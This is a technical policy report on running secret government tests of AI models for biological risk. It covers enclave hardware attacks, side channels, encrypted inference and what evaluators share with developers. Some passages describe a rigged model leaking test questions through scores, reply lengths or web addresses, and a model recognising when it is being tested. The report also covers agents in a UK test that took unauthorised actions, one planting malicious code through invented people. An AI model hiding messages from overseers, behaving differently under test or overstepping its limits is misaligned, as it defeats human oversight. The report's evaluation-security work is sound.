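Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit when they reviewed another Google service for NCC Group. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* concludes that users have strong protection against a rogue administrator, but that Google as an organisation could still extract their data if it decided to. The service runs its models on chips that Google designs and builds. If a double-blind test of a Google model used those chips instead of Nvidia's, the model's owner would also have made the chip.

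Others could get physical access too. De Meulemeester and colleagues list contractors, people who tamper with equipment during delivery, and governments that compel access. KU Leuven (2025), where some of the Battering RAM team work, says that attack leaves no trace. An agency testing a foreign company's model abroad would therefore have to consider the host country's government as well as the company.

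The agency could reduce the risk by running the test in a third company's data centre or in the agency's own building, though in the agency's building the owner would have to worry about the security of the model's weights. Inspectors from both sides could also open the server before the test, seal it and watch it until the enclave shuts down, which seems feasible for a test that takes a few hours.

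The agency should also check which machine it is connecting to. Attestation normally identifies the software but not the machine's location. Chuang and colleagues suggest listing the individual processors known to be in secure places and having the user send secrets only to those. The list would help only if nobody had tampered with those processors earlier, since someone with a stolen key could still forge convincing attestation reports.

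This check would also help against a newer problem, in which an attacker diverts the customer's connection to another machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research on this attack led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The team tried seven ways of tying an attestation report to an encrypted connection, and none prevented the diversion. The customer checked a genuine enclave but ended up encrypting data for a malicious machine. The flaw affected real products, including Meta's enclave service for WhatsApp. Before sending anything, the agency would want a specialist to test whether its own connection could be diverted.

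### Attacks that need no visit

A dishonest operator may not have to open the machine to attack an enclave. In 2026 researchers published several software-only attacks on AMD's enclaves. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one by a team at ETH Zurich. The attack interferes with how the chip sets up its memory protection during start-up, and it succeeded every time. The team could then decrypt a protected machine's memory and forge its attestation reports.

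AMD released firmware updates, but its bulletin, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, rates the flaw only 5.9 out of 10 for severity and mentions a possible loss of integrity, not of secrecy. An agency that read only the bulletin might not realise that its questions had been at risk. The researchers told AMD about the flaw in August 2025, about eight months before they published. During those months, an agency could have followed all the public advice and still used a vulnerable machine.

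A related attack, *Mior* (2026), again allowed a malicious operator to read protected memory or forge reports. *SKYFALL* recovers protected data from traces left inside the processor. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) covers a flaw that let an operator run its own code inside an enclave. AMD had already issued updates for most of the affected chips. The researchers advise operators to consider turning off hyperthreading, which lets one processor core run two tasks at once.

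Requiring the latest firmware is a sensible defence, but it works only if the chip reports its version accurately. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how to extract the root secret behind attestation from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using only software. Anyone with that secret could make an outdated machine appear up to date. The agency should therefore exclude Milan processors.

Intel's enclaves have software flaws too. Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature* (2026) reports that Google and Intel spent five months examining the firmware that manages TDX. They found five vulnerabilities, which Intel patched, and 35 other weaknesses or possible improvements. In August 2026, Intel (2026) announced further TDX flaws rated "high" in severity and released updates.

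Outsiders can't rebuild the lowest layers of this firmware, so they depend on the makers, and on reviewers the makers give access to, to check it. Intel (2026) advertises that AMD reported 77% more enclave firmware vulnerabilities than Intel did from 2023 to 2025. But Intel competes with AMD, and a company that looks harder for flaws will probably report more of them.

### Flaws in the program inside the enclave

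Attestation can show that the enclave is running the agreed program, but that program may have bugs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a mistake in how it reads incoming data could let an attacker take control of it. In a double-blind test, both sides supply data. The model's owner might be able to copy the agency's questions by supplying a weights file designed to exploit such a bug, and the agency might be able to copy the weights with a question designed the same way.

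The program inside the enclave should be small, with no services or software libraries that it doesn't need. The owner and the agency should both confirm that debugging is off, because a debugging mode lets the operator watch the program run. Once a bug has been fixed, they should each remove the old version from their lists of approved measurements. Otherwise, an attacker could restart that version, pass attestation and obtain the keys meant for its replacement.

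The tools that build the program also need protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 demonstration in which enclave developers' tools came from the maker's website over an unencrypted connection, so someone on the network could have replaced the tools with malicious copies. If two parties rebuild the program from the same source with the same corrupted compiler, they could get matching measurements even though the program is compromised. Obtaining their tools separately would reduce this risk.

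Code that nobody outside the owner has read, such as Google's proprietary components in the pilot, is harder to deal with. The agency could run it behind a separate program that controls all outgoing data. This could stop obvious copying, but hidden code could still affect the results and how long the test takes.

### Timing and message length

A side channel lets an observer infer secrets from how a system behaves, without reading its data directly. Encryption hides the words in a reply but usually not its length. If the enclave sends each token as soon as the model produces it, an observer can use the size of each message to estimate the length of each word. The observer can also roughly estimate the length of the whole reply from how long it takes.

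In a fixed test, the agency can prevent most of this by having the enclave pad all 2,000 replies to the same length and hold them until the end. At 8 kilobytes each, the replies would total 16 megabytes, which is easy to send. The enclave could also wait until an agreed time to send them.

Leaks inside the processor are harder to prevent. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research in which a malicious cloud operator infers data from timing and from how a protected program uses the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. Splitting a question into tokens involves looking up pieces of text in a table, so the pattern of lookups may depend on the words. Intel says programmers can prevent such leaks by following its guidance on side channels. But they would have to apply that guidance to all the code that handles the question, and ordinary AI software is written primarily for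 speed.

NCC Group found a timing leak in Google's Private AI Compute that might reveal which user had sent a request, though it rated the flaw hard to exploit. Google replied that traffic from many users makes it difficult to match requests to people. An enclave running only the agency's test would not have that protection.

### How much a score can reveal

Even a perfect enclave releases the results both sides agreed on. The agency can calculate how much information about its questions those results could give the owner.

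One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A result with *n* possible values carries at most log₂ *n* bits. If each of the 200 questions is marked right or wrong, the list of marks has 2²⁰⁰ possible values and can carry up to 200 bits. The number of right answers has only 201 possible values, from 0 to 200, so it carries at most log₂ 201, or about 7.7 bits.

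| What the owner receives | Possible values | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit |
| Score rounded to the nearest 5% | 21 | 4.4 bits |
| Total out of 200 | 201 | 7.7 bits |
| Total for 2,000 replies, with half points | 4,001 | 12 bits |
| A right-or-wrong mark for each question | 2²⁰⁰ | 200 bits |
| Transcripts of 2,000 replies, 3 kilobytes each | Practically unlimited | 48 million bits |

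For comparison, English text contains very roughly one bit of information per character once a good language model has removed what is predictable. A 500-character question therefore contains about 500 bits, and all 200 questions about 100,000. The list of marks could carry less than half of one question, but full transcripts have room for the whole test many times over. Even an honest model often repeats much of the question in its reply.

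The figures in the table are upper limits, and the total reveals almost nothing about the wording of the questions if the model hasn't been rigged. The limits matter if the owner has built the model, or the code that serves it, to encode prompts in its answers. Suppose the owner prepares a numbered list of 200 organisms. Hidden code reads the agency's questions, recognizes that they concern [organism B], number 87 on the list, and gives exactly 87 correct answers. The owner learns from the total which organism worries the agency.

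The trick works only if the model knows the answers to at least 87 questions and the code can predict how the agency will mark them. An unexpectedly low score might also look suspicious. But the owner could use only the last digit of the score. The code could then signal one of ten subjects by making up to nine correct answers wrong, which would barely change the score.

An allow-list of functions would not stop this, because the hidden code leaks information through the approved result rather than in a separate message. The owner could also train the behaviour into the weights, where the agency couldn't find it by reading code. Such an attack seems unlikely, because the owner would risk its reputation for very little information, but an agency with classified questions would have to plan for it.

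### Why repeated runs add up

Ten separate totals can carry up to about 77 bits. At 7.7 bits per run, the code could send one 500-bit question in 66 runs by sending a different part each time. If the owner received a mark for every question, three runs would be enough.

An owner could also learn about the test questions from repeated runs, without any secret code. It might submit one version of its model that knows about [organism B] but little else, then another that knows only about [organism C]. From each score, the owner could estimate how many of the 200 questions concern that organism. To catch this, the agency would have to notice that it was testing versions the owner never meant to release.

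There are several ways to limit the leakage:

- **Release less.** The agency can receive the replies and give the owner only a rounded score or a pass. A score published in a report counts too, because the owner can read it.
- **Fix the model in advance.** The owner gives the agency a hash of the weights before the test, and the enclave checks that it has received the same version.
- **Limit the number of runs.** Three scores rounded to the nearest 5% carry at most about 13 bits between them. Any further run would need a new agreement.
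- **Start each run afresh.** The design in *Attestable Audits* gives each user session a new enclave with empty memory and no permanent storage, so nothing remains from earlier prompts.

These limits have to cover side channels as well. If the owner ran the data centre and hidden code could choose the second within an hour at which the test finished, the finishing time alone could carry almost 12 bits, more than the total score out of 200. If each of the 2,000 replies could have any of 1,000 lengths, the lengths together could carry about 20,000 bits, enough for 40 complete questions. An agency that hid the score but let reply lengths vary would leave this larger leak open.

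The agency's results might also reveal something about the owner's weights. Output limits like those in *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* would help protect them, but if the limits are too strict, the agency can't read the replies it needs to score.

### Red-teamers and agents

A fixed list of questions suits an enclave because the two sides can agree in advance on the number of prompts, the maximum length of each reply and the finishing time. Red-teamers can't plan this precisely, because a promising attack may need 20 more attempts or 500.

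Testers have to see the full replies during the test, so the enclave can't hold everything until the end. The lengths of the encrypted replies could then reveal how the attack is going. A long run of short refusals followed by several long replies would suggest when a jailbreak had worked. The enclave could pad every reply and send replies at fixed intervals, but the testers would wait longer.

The owner would worry that a long exchange gives the evaluator more material for imitating the model. *Attestable Audits* acknowledges that its design doesn't prevent this. A daily limit on replies would protect the owner, but the red-teamers might reach it just as an attack was starting to work. The owner and evaluator could instead agree on a large allowance for the whole exercise, which the red-teamers could save for their most promising attacks.

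The enclave protects the questions partly by restricting outgoing messages, but an agent being tested may need to search the web or run programs on another computer. The data centre's operator can also see which outside services the agent contacts, even if it can't read the messages.

A model built to leak its prompts could leak them much more easily if it had internet access. If each character in a web address can be one of 64 symbols, it carries six bits, so 84 characters can hold a 500-bit question. Someone checking the traffic might see only an ordinary-looking link with a long code at the end.

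The agency could put the agent's tools and simulated websites inside the protected environment. This would work for many programming tasks and some cyberattack tests, but each added program needs review and could contain another bug. If the test depends on live internet access, an enclave can still protect the weights, but it can't hide the agent's searches from the sites that receive them.

### Very large models

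The trials on recent GPUs suggest that speed is no longer a major obstacle for a fixed test, but model size still is. The eight H200s in Pour Demain's test have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take up 1,000 gigabytes and leave 128 for everything else. A model with two trillion weights would need newer chips with more memory or a second server.

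When a test runs on several servers, the agency has to check an attestation report for each one, and the servers have to check each other before they exchange data. The connections between them also need protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left this protection out of their 2025 design, and the Gemini pilot, which used a single GPU, didn't test it.

Each additional server also gives an attacker another machine to tamper with. A server that runs only part of the model may never receive the question as text, but someone might be able to reconstruct the question from the numbers the server processes. If the model's owner runs the data centre, the agency's inspectors would have to guard every server in the cluster, because a single interposer could expose the test.

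## Computing on encrypted prompts without trusted hardware

An enclave decrypts the agency's questions inside the processor, so their secrecy depends on the chip's security and on who has physical access to it. Some cryptographic methods keep the questions encrypted the whole time they are on the owner's machines. These methods rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so the owner could run the test on ordinary GPUs in its own building without learning what the agency asked.

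### Arithmetic on numbers the owner can't read

With homomorphic encryption, the agency encrypts a question and keeps the key. The owner runs the model on the encrypted question and gets an encrypted reply, which only the agency can read.

A toy version shows how this is possible. Suppose the owner's whole model consists of two secret weights, 2 and 4. It multiplies the agency's two secret numbers by those weights and adds the results. The agency's numbers are 3 and 5, so the right answer is 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 26. The agency picks a secret key, 100,003, and disguises its numbers:

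| Step | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Secret number | 3 | 5 |
| Multiply by 100 and add a small random error | 302 | 501 |
| Add a random multiple of the key | 302 + 7 × 100,003 = 700,323 | 501 + 4 × 100,003 = 400,513 |

The owner receives only 700,323 and 400,513. It applies its weights and returns 2 × 700,323 + 4 × 400,513 = 3,002,698. The agency divides this by its key and keeps the remainder, 2,608. It then divides the remainder by 100 to get 26.08, which it rounds to 26.

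This toy would be easy to break, but real schemes also add small random errors that grow as the owner computes. If the owner multiplied the toy result by 7, the error would rise from 8 to 56, and the agency would read 183 instead of 182. A real system therefore has to stop regularly for bootstrapping, a slow operation that refreshes an encrypted number so the owner can keep computing on it. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, timed one bootstrap at 0.37 seconds on an Nvidia H100, roughly a thousand times as long as a multiplication.

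The toy example protects the agency better than it protects the owner. Because the agency knows which errors and multiples it used, it can work out from the owner's total that 2a + b = 8 and 7a + 4b = 30, where a and b are the owner's weights. The only solution is a = 2 and b = 4. To prevent this, a real owner would have to add randomness of its own before returning a result.

*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the model's weights as public, which is reasonable for the open-weight model it uses. In its system, the user converts each token into numbers and then encrypts them. The owner of a closed model would have to give the user the table for that conversion, which in Llama-3-8B contains about half a billion of the 8 billion weights.

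### Why language models are slow under encryption

Most of these systems use CKKS, a scheme that packs tens of thousands of numbers into one encrypted unit and can only add, multiply and shift them. That is enough for the matrix multiplications in a transformer, the design behind today's language models. But a transformer also has non-linear steps, such as softmax, which uses exponentials and a division to turn relevance scores for earlier tokens into proportions that add up to one.

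The owner has to replace these functions with polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 approximates the exponential function well when x is small. At x = 0.1 it gives 1.105, which is correct to three decimal places, but at x = 5 it gives 18.5 instead of 148.4. Covering a wider range takes more terms, which means more multiplications and usually more bootstraps. The owner can't see the encrypted values, so it has to allow for the widest range they might span.

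Fan and colleagues chose their ranges by running the model on ordinary text and adding a 20% margin. They acknowledge that some inputs may still fall outside these ranges. Specialist questions about [procedure A] might produce unusual values, and the owner wouldn't see that the polynomial had become inaccurate. The agency would be wise to first compare the model's answers to harmless specialist questions with and without encryption.

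Non-linear steps are especially slow when the model is generating a reply. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) made generation much faster by storing encrypted results from earlier tokens and reusing them. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) profiled Cachemir and found that non-linear steps took more than 70% of the remaining time. For some of these steps, such as division, ROSETTA switches to a second encryption scheme and looks up the answer in a table without revealing which entry it used. In one comparison, this cut the time for softmax from 44.1 seconds to 22.2.

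Matrix multiplication can also be the bottleneck. When Fan and colleagues adapted an older system to Llama-3-8B, the multiplications took about three-quarters of the time in the layer they profiled, largely because the software repeatedly converted the same weights into the form CKKS requires. Arranging the data differently cut the time for a 128-token prompt from 1,652 seconds to 366.

### The fastest results so far

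A language model processes the whole prompt first and then generates the reply one token at a time. Encrypted systems have become fairly quick at processing the prompt. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) processed a prompt with Llama-3-8B in 43 seconds. In encoded form, the model needs 112 terabytes of memory, which *Cerium* compressed by a factor of more than 100. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) cut the time for 128 encrypted tokens to 21.6 seconds on eight GPUs.

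Generation is much slower. The best figure comes from Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, at 33 seconds per token.

| System | Model | Hardware | Processing the prompt | Each generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 4090s | 85 seconds | 33 seconds |
| TurboFHE, by You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 8 RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 seconds | Not tested |
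| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | 366 seconds | Not tested |
| Cachemir, by Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 A100 | Included in the next column | 97 seconds |
| ROSETTA, by Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 A100 | Not tested | 311 seconds |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | 1 H100 | 4,630 seconds | 544 seconds |

The Cachemir and ROSETTA figures are sums of timings for separate parts of the model, and they are hard to compare. Cachemir reports 97 seconds per token, but ROSETTA reports 490 seconds for its own version of Cachemir. The actual time per token for a system like this could therefore differ from the published figure by a factor of five.

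Park and colleagues encrypt only the last 128 tokens of a prompt of up to 4,096 tokens. That could suit the agency, which could send its general instructions in plain text and encrypt only the question. At about four characters per token, a 500-character question would just fit.

Kanpak and Unat's system is the slowest in the table, even though GPT-2 small is tiny, because its server chooses each next token under encryption. In the other systems, the user's computer has to decrypt the model's scores for the next token, choose one, encrypt it and send it back. Kanpak and Unat's system lets the user go offline until the reply is ready. The agency could easily leave a computer connected, so it would probably prefer the faster systems. The owner might object to those, because the agency would receive a score for every possible next token. Bucknall and colleagues note that such scores can help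 an outsider work out undisclosed details of a model's design.

Encryption seems to reduce the quality of replies only slightly. ROSETTA made Llama-3-8B about 1.6% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text. Kanpak and Unat found that encrypted selection can pick the second-best token when the top two are almost tied. This would matter little to an agency that asks every question ten times.

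Jayashankar and colleagues say their encryption still leaves some facts visible to the owner, including the length of the prompt, the number of tokens generated and the choice of model. Kanpak and Unat mention a known attack on CKKS that recovers the secret key from decryption results, so the agency shouldn't give the owner raw decrypted numbers, even to help it investigate a fault.

### What the agency's test would cost

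The agency's 2,000 replies come to about 1.5 million tokens. At 33 seconds per token, an eight-GPU machine like Park and colleagues' would take about 573 days to generate them, plus up to two days to process the prompts. A GPU working on unencrypted prompts could do the same work with a model of similar size in about two hours.

Eight GPUs running for 573 days use about 110,000 GPU-hours. ROSETTA's figure implies about 130,000. The Cambridge team paid $0.89 per GPU-hour, so 110,000 would cost about $98,000. Each reply is independent, so 50 eight-GPU machines could finish in under 12 days. These figures are probably underestimates, because each reply would add several hundred encrypted tokens to the 128 in the prompt.

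A government could afford that, but only for a small model. Kanpak and Unat's formula implies that a model with 70 billion weights needs about 3.7 times as many bootstraps per token as Llama-3-8B, and the leading models are much larger. Many large models also save computation by using only some of their weights for each token. Under encryption the owner couldn't tell which weights a token needed, so it would presumably have to use them all. A model that produced 10,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer would take about 14 times as long to test.

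Multiple-choice questions take far less computation, because the model only has to process the prompt and score the options. TurboFHE takes 85.3 seconds per prompt on one GPU. Using eight GPUs on one prompt is only about four times as fast, so the agency would finish sooner by giving each GPU its own question. It could then process 200 questions in about 36 minutes. The agency wouldn't need to ask each question ten times, since the scores already show how likely the model is to choose each option.

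### Sharing the work between computers

Secure multi-party computation lets several computers work on data that none of them can read alone. It usually starts with secret sharing. To share the number 25 among three computers, the agency picks two random numbers below 100, say 61 and 83, then chooses the third, 81, so that the last two digits of the total are 25 (61 + 83 + 81 = 225). Each computer gets one of the three numbers, which by itself is random.

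The computers can add secrets without exchanging messages. If the agency shares 12 as 40, 30 and 42, each computer adds its two shares and keeps the last two digits, which gives 1, 13 and 23. These add up to 37, the sum of 25 and 12.

Multiplication is harder. The product of the two secrets is (61 + 83 + 81) × (40 + 30 + 42), which expands into nine smaller products. Each computer can calculate one of these from its own shares, but the other six combine numbers held by different computers. So whenever the computers multiply two secrets, they have to exchange messages disguised with more random numbers. Non-linear functions require many such exchanges.

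For a language model, this means a lot of traffic. To generate one token, Llama-3-8B computes about 43,000 numbers by matrix multiplication in each of its 32 layers. In an efficient three-computer scheme, each computer sends at least one 8-byte number per result, or about 11 megabytes per token. For the agency's 1.5 million tokens, each computer would send at least 16.5 terabytes, not counting the non-linear steps.

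Waiting for messages can be a bigger problem than sending them. *FuseFSS* (2026), a system for two computers with a GPU each, models a long-distance connection with a delay of 4 milliseconds and a local one with a delay of 0.5 milliseconds. If each layer needed 50 rounds of messages, the delays alone would add 6.4 seconds per token over the long-distance connection and 0.8 seconds over the local one. For a 750-token reply, that would add up to 80 minutes over the long-distance connection and 10 minutes over the local one, although the computers could work on other replies in the meantime.

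*PUMA* (2023) reported that a 7-billion-weight Llama model run this way took about five minutes to generate a single token. At that rate, generating the agency's replies one after another would take 14 years. Newer systems are faster, but the Cachemir paper still cites heavy communication as a reason to prefer homomorphic encryption.

The agency and the owner also have to decide who runs the computers. In a two-computer scheme, they can run one each. Three-computer schemes are often more efficient, but they typically give each computer two of the three shares, so any two computers can reconstruct everything. If the agency, the owner and a university each ran one, the university could help the owner read the questions or help the agency copy the weights. The university would be less dangerous than an escrow host, which holds both secrets by itself, but the agency and the owner would each still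 have to trust it not to help the other.

### Proofs that protect the model but not the test

The owner of an encrypted service could secretly run a weaker model to get a safer-looking score. Homomorphic encryption wouldn't expose this, because it hides the question without proving that the answer was computed correctly.

A zero-knowledge proof could verify a model's test score without revealing its weights. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) use such proofs in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The owner publishes a hash of the weights, runs the model on a public test, and produces a proof that the weights with that hash achieved the stated score. Anyone can check the proof.

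This doesn't help keep the questions secret, because whoever produces the proof needs every number in the calculation. The agency doesn't have the weights, so the owner has to produce the proof and needs the questions in readable form to do it. Bucknall and colleagues point out that both South and colleagues' scheme and a 2024 auditing scheme by Waiwitlikhit and others assume the owner can see the whole audit.

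In principle, the owner could compute on encrypted questions and also prove that it used the right model. But it would then have to prove every step of a calculation that is already thousands of times slower than normal.

For ordinary, unencrypted runs, the extra time needed to check the provider's work is becoming small. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that its checks added 0.97% to a ten-second run of a 13-billion-weight Llama model for the provider, and 0.12% for the person checking. This could be useful to an evaluator who doesn't mind the owner reading the questions but wants evidence of which model answered them.

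### Splitting or disguising the prompt

Other schemes disguise the prompt without fully encrypting it, to save time. In one, the agency runs the first few layers of the model itself and sends the owner the resulting numbers instead of the text. The owner has to give the agency those layers, and may still be able to work out much of the prompt from the numbers.

Suppose the question has 125 tokens and the model's vocabulary has about 128,000. The owner couldn't feasibly guess the whole question at once, but can recover it one token at a time, because in most language models the numbers at each position depend only on that token and the ones before it. The owner runs all 128,000 possible first tokens through the same layers, finds the one that produces matching numbers, and then repeats the process for each later token. This takes at most about 16 million guesses for the whole question, and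 a GPU can test thousands at a time.

Shuffling the numbers before sending them doesn't prevent this, because the owner can sort both lists and compare them. Adding random noise makes matching less certain, but the owner can still pick the closest match. Enough noise to make that match unreliable would probably also spoil the reply.

The agency could instead send half of each question from one account and half from another. This works badly for a question like the agency's, because the model can't identify what is wrong with [procedure A] without information about [organism B]. Replacing [organism B] with a code word also withholds that information, and if the agency describes the organism well enough for the model to answer, the owner can use the same model to identify it.

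Confidential prompting, which Gim, Li and Zhong proposed in 2024, keeps the model's stored information about the prompt in a separate protected process, which the main model uses as it generates the reply. It also hides the real prompt among similar fake ones. But the protected process runs in an enclave, so the scheme still depends on trusted hardware. The owner's server also handles the reply in readable form, and a reply about [organism B] would reveal much of the question.

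### Tests that are practical now

Homomorphic encryption is fast enough today for a few hundred multiple-choice or one-word questions on a model with about 8 billion weights. Since the agency can run an open-weight model itself, the method is most useful for small closed models, perhaps including specialised biology models if they have a similar design. The owner would have to share the model's scores and its table for converting tokens, and use extra randomness to protect the rest of its weights.

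An agency with hundreds of GPUs and a good reason not to use an enclave could get long replies from a small model. Red-teaming is much less practical, because a tester would wait hours for each reply before deciding what to try next.

Encrypted computation is rapidly getting faster. THOR, a system published in 2025, took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, on an A100. TurboFHE takes 24.6 seconds on the same type of GPU. If generation sped up by the same factor, the agency's 573 days would shrink to about 23. A leading model with a hundred times as many weights would probably still take years on the same machine.

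## What the model owner needs to be told, and who checks the evaluator

If an enclave or encryption hides the agency's test perfectly, the model's owner knows only what the agency decides to tell it. Suppose the agency finds that a new model can reliably correct mistakes in [procedure A]. Only the owner can retrain the model, improve its safeguards or postpone its release, but it hasn't seen any of the questions or replies. Neither the owner nor the public can tell whether the test was any good.

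### Why owners want to see a failure

An owner usually needs examples of a fault to fix it. Outside testers of OpenAI's GPT-4o found that the model sometimes imitated the voice of the person speaking to it. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI used data from those tests to build safeguards and to check whether the model strayed from its preset voices. With only a one-line description of the problem, OpenAI's engineers would have had to reproduce the fault before they could test a fix.

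An owner may also be able to help testers find more, as Anthropic's staff argued after METR's early audit. Bucknall and colleagues would prefer the owner to tell the tester more about the model. Anthropic has since tried something like this. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving government testers the design of its safeguards, a list of known weaknesses and live scores from its classifiers. But the testers were in daily contact with Anthropic at critical times, so the flaws they found don't show how well they would have done if they had worked in secret.

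An owner also has reason to check that testers stay within the agreed limits. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs of its cyber tests. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the actions. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the provider's cyber safeguards. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

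An owner could reasonably object to a secret test that carries this kind of risk, but it has less reason to watch the agency ask a model 200 questions on an isolated machine.

### What an owner could do with the details

Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows that a manufacturer that knows a test in detail can design its product to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues quote the US Environmental Protection Agency's finding that the cars' software recognised the official test using cues that precisely matched the test's conditions. They think it reasonable to suppose that Volkswagen couldn't have written such software if it had known less about those conditions, although they accept that the regulator had reasons to publish them.

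Knowing the scoring method can be enough to let a model's owner distort the result. If the owner of a filter knows that the agency will count only how many dangerous prompts the filter catches, the owner can get a perfect score by blocking nearly everything. That would make the filter useless to ordinary biologists without lowering its score.

A model may recognise that it is being tested, even if its owner has never seen the test, and behave differently than it would in real use. The AI Security Institute tested a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 and found that, when asked, it was slightly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 at distinguishing tests from real use, according to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5.

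The other argument for secrecy is that a failure report can be more dangerous than the question it describes, because it pairs the question with a reply that an expert has marked correct. If the owner used the report to generate new tests, as OpenAI has done with its red-teamers' prompts, one question about [organism B] could become hundreds, stored in places the agency doesn't know about.

### What government testers have passed on

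The AI Security Institute says it works with AI companies to inform governments about the risks and to help developers strengthen their models. A secret test can inform governments while doing little to help developers. In the best-documented cases, government testers shared a great deal with developers.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI told the company immediately about the attack it had developed on ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. (In this account, it was CAISI's testers who first thought the underlying flaws were useless to an attacker, while CyberScoop attributed that view to OpenAI's engineers.)

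The British institute's work with OpenAI took longer. From May 2025, the institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute tried again. The teams met about once a week, and the institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing its products or how it enforced its rules, and to others by retraining its classifiers.

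By the end, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Its testers could still find attacks that worked on many requests, but these attacks required sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, so an ordinary attacker would probably have lost access before finding one. NIST credits CAISI's research with security improvements at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

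For nuclear evaluations of Anthropic's models, the NNSA shares only high-level metrics and guidance with the company, to protect sensitive nuclear information, according to Anthropic's system card. The guidance also helped Anthropic build a classifier for nuclear conversations. Anthropic runs no nuclear evaluations of its own and doesn't publish the NNSA's results, so it relies on a test it can't see.

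These cases differ in what the testers had to reveal. The quick fixes at OpenAI and Anthropic concerned safeguards and software, where the main finding was a method of attack, which a tester can often demonstrate on a harmless subject. But when the agency finds that a model can provide too much information about [procedure A], the evidence is the hazardous material itself. The success of the 2025 collaborations is therefore good evidence for sharing jailbreaks but weak evidence for sharing classified questions.

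### From a score to a full example

The agency has several options between telling the owner nothing and handing over its transcripts. Suppose the version of the model without safeguards answers 140 of the 200 questions correctly, including 18 of the 20 about [procedure A].

| What the agency sends | What it reveals | What the owner can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The total score, 140 out of 200 | Very little about the questions | Decide whether to delay the release or strengthen its safeguards generally |
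| Scores by topic, such as 18 out of 20 on [procedure A] | Which subjects the agency tests, and how heavily | Concentrate on the most worrying subject |
| A redacted description of the failure | The kind of task and its difficulty | Write harmless tests of the same skill |
| Three full examples, shown to cleared staff | Those three questions and replies, to those people | Reproduce the failure and check a fix against it |
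| A new score after each fix | A little more each time | Learn whether the fix worked |

A total score is most useful if both sides agree beforehand on what it would mean. Anthropic sets thresholds for some of its own tests. On one set of long virology tasks, a score below 50% rules out a worrying level of ability, a score above 80% indicates that the model has it, and anything in between calls for more testing. If the agency's test had similar thresholds, the owner could choose its safeguards without reading any of the questions, though it still wouldn't know where the problem was.

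Scores by topic help with that, but they are less certain. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry, gives the example of a model answering 83 of 100 questions correctly. On a different set of similar questions, it could plausibly score from 74% to 89%. By the same calculation, the plausible range for the agency's total of 70% is about 63% to 76%. For 18 right out of 20, the range is about 70% to 97%, roughly twice as wide. The agency might need more questions on [procedure A] before it could tell the owner whether a small change in that score was more than chance variation.

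A list of topics can also be secret. The agency could replace "[procedure A] on [organism B]" with "laboratory troubleshooting", which conceals the organism but gives the owner a much larger area to search.

A redacted description can show how hard a test question is without revealing its contents. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that blacks out the sensitive names and steps but includes roughly how many words are missing and how hard the question is compared with the others. ISED suggests that evaluators describe how they built and checked a dangerous dataset and, where possible, add synthetic examples. The owner's biologists could then write questions about [organism H], the harmless relative, and see whether the model shows the same skill.

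If the owner still can't reproduce the failure, cleared employees may need to see real examples. They could run the questions on an approved machine and confirm that a fix works, without copying anything into the company's ordinary training data. Their uncleared colleagues would have to build most of the fix from the redacted description.

A retest is much more informative if it includes questions the agency has withheld from the owner. If the owner has seen three questions and the new version of the model no longer answers those three but still answers the rest, the owner has probably just patched those examples. A fix that also works on the withheld questions is more convincing. The agency should still limit retests, because an owner that gets a new score after every small change can gradually tune its model to the test.

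### Who checks a secret test

The agency may have made mistakes too. If ten of its 200 reference answers are wrong, a model that knows the right ones could score five percentage points too low and look safer than it is. The agency might also want a particular result, for example if its government is in a dispute with the owner. ISED advises evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, but disclosure doesn't help anyone find errors in classified reference answers.

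One response is to check the evaluator instead of the test. Bucknall and colleagues suggest an accreditation scheme, in which a separate body would approve evaluators that met a quality standard. The accrediting body might give an evaluator a model whose abilities the body already knew and see whether the evaluator could measure them. No such scheme exists for AI evaluators. Bucknall and colleagues see an early form of one in the European Commission's power to appoint independent experts, but that power doesn't create a general standard.

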